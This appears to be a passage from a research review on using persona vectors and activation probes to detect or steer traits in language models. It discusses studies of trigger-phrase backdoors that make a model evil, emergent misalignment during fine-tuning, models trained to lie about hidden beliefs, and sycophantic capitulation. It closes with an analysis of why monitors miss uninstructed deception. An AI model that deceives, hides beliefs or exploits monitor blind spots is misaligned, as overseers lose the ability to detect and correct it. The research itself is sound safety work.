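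The filter would remove very little from the honest group. If a group's average score is *m*, at most *m*/50 of its responses can score 50 or more. The highest averages reported for the honest group were 0.4 for fabrication and 2.3 for omission, so at most about 1% and 5% of its responses, respectively, could score that high.

These shares also limit how far the filter could turn each direction. With the less favorable set of averages, it could turn the fabrication direction by at most 11 degrees and the omission direction by at most 27. These bounds assume that in each group the average kept and average dropped responses differ by no more than the length of the filtered vector. The instructed and spontaneous directions are 59 degrees apart for fabrication and 64 for omission. If the filter moved the instructed direction straight toward the spontaneous one, their cosine would rise only from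 0.519 to 0.67 for fabrication, but it could rise from 0.435 to 0.79 for omission.

Under this assumption, the lack of a filter can't explain most of the gap for fabrication. It might explain much of the gap for omission, but how the judge scores responses makes this harder to estimate. Some responses that failed the omission cut-off may have been fabrications, which are deceptive but not in the way the prompt asked. The limits also come from the prompts used to evaluate steering, and the model may have complied more or less often on the extraction prompts.

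### Traits installed by fine-tuning

A fine-tuned model can show a trait without any instruction in its prompt. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on evil, sycophantic or hallucinating answers to questions about health, careers and car maintenance. GPT-5 wrote the answers under a prompt that demanded the trait, but the training examples printed in the paper contain only the question and the answer.

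They then built persona vectors using Chen and colleagues' procedure and measured how far fine-tuning on the health questions had moved Qwen's activations along the evil vector. Larger shifts were associated with stronger evil expression after training. Evil answers caused much larger shifts than merely incorrect ones, which hardly raised the evil score.

In another experiment, Su and colleagues trained the model to be evil only when a trigger phrase came before the question. They used 500 examples with the trigger and evil answers, and 500 with the same questions, normal answers and no trigger. Both the projection onto the evil vector and the evil score rose sharply with the trigger and stayed near baseline without it.

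So a vector extracted from instructed responses can detect a trait instilled by training. But the test was easy, because a vector that tracked only melodrama would also have passed. GPT-5 wrote the training answers under a prompt that called it an evil assistant and required overt malice, much like the prompts used to extract evil vectors, and the answers are theatrical as a result. One reply to a question about ankle pain begins, "Ah, the sweet prospect of your body's betrayal!" A meaningless trigger would be a better test than the one in the printed example, "persona:evil", which names the trait in the prompt.

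Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) used less theatrical training data in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model misbehave on unrelated topics. They rebuilt the evil vector with the trait filter for four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They then saved a copy of each model every ten training steps, measured its movement along the vector and used a regression to predict how often it would give misaligned answers. The test data included training runs on risky financial advice and on plausible but harmful professional advice.

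Of 468 saved copies, 217 counted as dangerous because more than 6% of their scored answers were misaligned. The table compares the filtered evil vector with seven directions for traits such as honesty, harmlessness and sycophancy. Nghiem and colleagues computed those seven directions at the last prompt token, without generating or filtering any responses.

| Directions | Regression method | Dangerous copies missed | False alarms among safe copies |
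|---|---|---|---|
| Evil, filtered | Ridge (linear) | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Evil, filtered | Random forest (nonlinear) | 14.7% | 8.4% |
| Seven traits, purely prompted | Ridge (linear) | 16.6% | 21.1% |
| Seven traits, purely prompted | Random forest (nonlinear) | 1.8% | 2.0% |

The filtered vector clearly contains information about misalignment that no prompt requested. With ridge regression, it ranked dangerous copies above safe ones with an AUROC of 0.939, about the same as the 0.936 for the seven purely prompted directions together. The two approaches also differ in their traits, their number of directions and the tokens they use, so this comparison doesn't show whether filtering helps. With the random forest, the seven purely prompted directions had the highest AUROC of all, 0.989, so good detection of this kind doesn't depend on a trait filter. The task was easier than monitoring single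 responses, because each prediction used an average over many prompts and a regression fitted to earlier training runs of the same model.

The fine-tuning method may also matter. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Drake and Eberstadt studied a 32-billion-parameter model trained on insecure code. Low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights, moved the model along a persona axis, but full fine-tuning on the same data did not. Nghiem and colleagues found much more agreement between the two methods. On harmful data, the movements across their seven traits had cosines of at least 0.91. Even so, monitors calibrated on low-rank training missed about 22% of dangerous copies from full fine-tuning.

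For lies, the drop from prompted to trained behavior can be much larger than in Luikham's study. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide something about themselves. One, for example, assumed the user was a woman but denied having any such belief when asked. The models' written reasoning confirmed that they held the beliefs they denied. Detectors based on activations or output probabilities had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained ones.

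These detectors aren't persona vectors, and the trained models differ from Luikham's in many ways. But Luikham's two datasets were unusually alike, because GPT-5 mini wrote the scenarios for both and the system prompt always contained the fact that an honest answer would report. Luikham's score of 0.893 may therefore be higher than it would be for other forms of deception.

### Sycophancy nobody asked for

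Sycophancy is a convenient test because models often agree with users without being told to. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce it using vectors that Lu and colleagues had made for characters such as a skeptic and a judge. Lu and colleagues had filtered the responses for role-play, and none of their character prompts targeted sycophancy.

The test used 300 philosophy questions. In each, the user stated an opinion and the model chose between two answers, one of which agreed with the user. Kelkar and colleagues measured the log-probability of the agreeing answer minus that of the other, so a negative change means less sycophancy. They compared the character vectors with a sycophancy vector built from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers.

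| Vector | Change in Gemma 2 27B | Change in Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Built for sycophancy | −0.88 | −1.97 |
| Skeptic | −0.71 | −1.82 |
| Devil's Advocate | −0.52 | −2.27 |
| Judge | −0.56 | −1.70 |
| Random, average of ten | −0.15 | −0.76 |

On average, the three character vectors had 68% of the targeted vector's effect in Gemma and 98% in Qwen. The Qwen result is weaker evidence because random vectors also reduced sycophancy there, and their effects varied widely. The character vectors' effects were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond the random average in Qwen, compared with 2.5 to 3.8 in Gemma. In addition, the Judge vector reduced Qwen's rate of sycophantic choices by only 4.4 percentage points, compared with 20.9 for the targeted vector.

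Filtered responses to instructions can thus yield a vector that changes uninstructed behavior, at least in Gemma, but this doesn't show that the vector measures that behavior. Every character vector had an absolute cosine similarity below 0.17 with the targeted vector. Steering toward agreeable characters, such as a peacekeeper, also failed to raise sycophancy reliably. A skeptical character may lower sycophancy simply by disagreeing more, which would reveal little about where the model represents sycophancy. Kelkar and colleagues did not include a sycophancy persona vector, so their results can't show whether one would have done better.

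Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, started from spontaneous behavior instead. They asked Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B trivia questions and then pushed back, for instance by asking "Are you sure?" or claiming to be an expert. When the first answer was right, Qwen switched to a wrong one 41.8% of the time and Llama 43.1%. For each question with both outcomes, Aamir and Bin Adil took the average activation before the model gave in and subtracted the average before it held firm. They then averaged these differences across questions.

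The resulting direction seemed to work on the data used to build it, with AUROCs of up to 0.81 in an early Qwen sample and 0.71 in Llama. On held-out questions, the best AUROCs were 0.582 and 0.548, far below the 0.70 set in advance as the minimum for a usable direction. Spontaneous vectors often come from small samples, so testing them on held-out questions is essential.

At the last prompt token, the same method detected whether the prompt contained any pushback with an AUROC of 1.000, but it barely predicted how the model would respond. Luikham's spontaneous probes did little better than chance at the same position. The models also always chose their most probable next token, so a question could have both outcomes only under different kinds of pushback. Each comparison therefore mixed the model's behavior with the wording of the user's objection.

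The null result doesn't rule out a direction in larger models or at response tokens. Vennemeyer and colleagues recorded activations after the model had stated its answer, and found the same separation between sycophantic and genuine agreement across several datasets and model families. But their labeled examples don't show whether the direction could predict when a model is about to give in.

### Why a vector can steer well and detect badly

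The response-token results support the idea that instructed and spontaneous behavior have something in common. Whatever else is in the vector is a bigger problem for detection, partly because a monitor needs a threshold as well as a direction.

In the earlier toy example, evil responses averaged (6, 4) and kind ones (2, 1), where the first number represents cruelty and the second an instruction to be cruel. Their projections onto the vector were 7.2 and 2.2, so a monitor might raise an alarm above the midpoint, 4.7. An uninstructed response at (5, 1) is nearly as cruel as the average evil one, but its projection is 4.6, so the monitor misses it. A monitor that used cruelty alone would have a threshold of 4 and would catch it. Steering with the original vector would still increase cruelty.

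Filtering doesn't necessarily help. Suppose it removes weak responses and moves the evil average to (7, 4). The vector's cosine to the cruelty axis rises from 0.80 to 0.86. But the midpoint threshold rises to 5.1, while the projection of the uninstructed response rises only to 4.8, so the monitor misses it by a wider margin. Setting the threshold with uninstructed examples would avoid this problem.

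As this example predicts, Luikham's instructed probes missed more deception than the spontaneous ones without raising more false alarms. A poor threshold can't be the whole explanation, though, because the instructed probes were also worse at ranking responses. Their AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, was 0.918, compared with 0.981 for the spontaneous probes.

The missing comparison would need little new data. A researcher could score Luikham's instructed responses for trait expression, then compute directions from response tokens with and without the responses that failed. The researcher could test both sets of directions on held-out spontaneous responses, using thresholds set on a separate spontaneous sample. Omission is the more promising case, because the filter could remove up to 40% of the omission responses but at most 18% of the fabrications.
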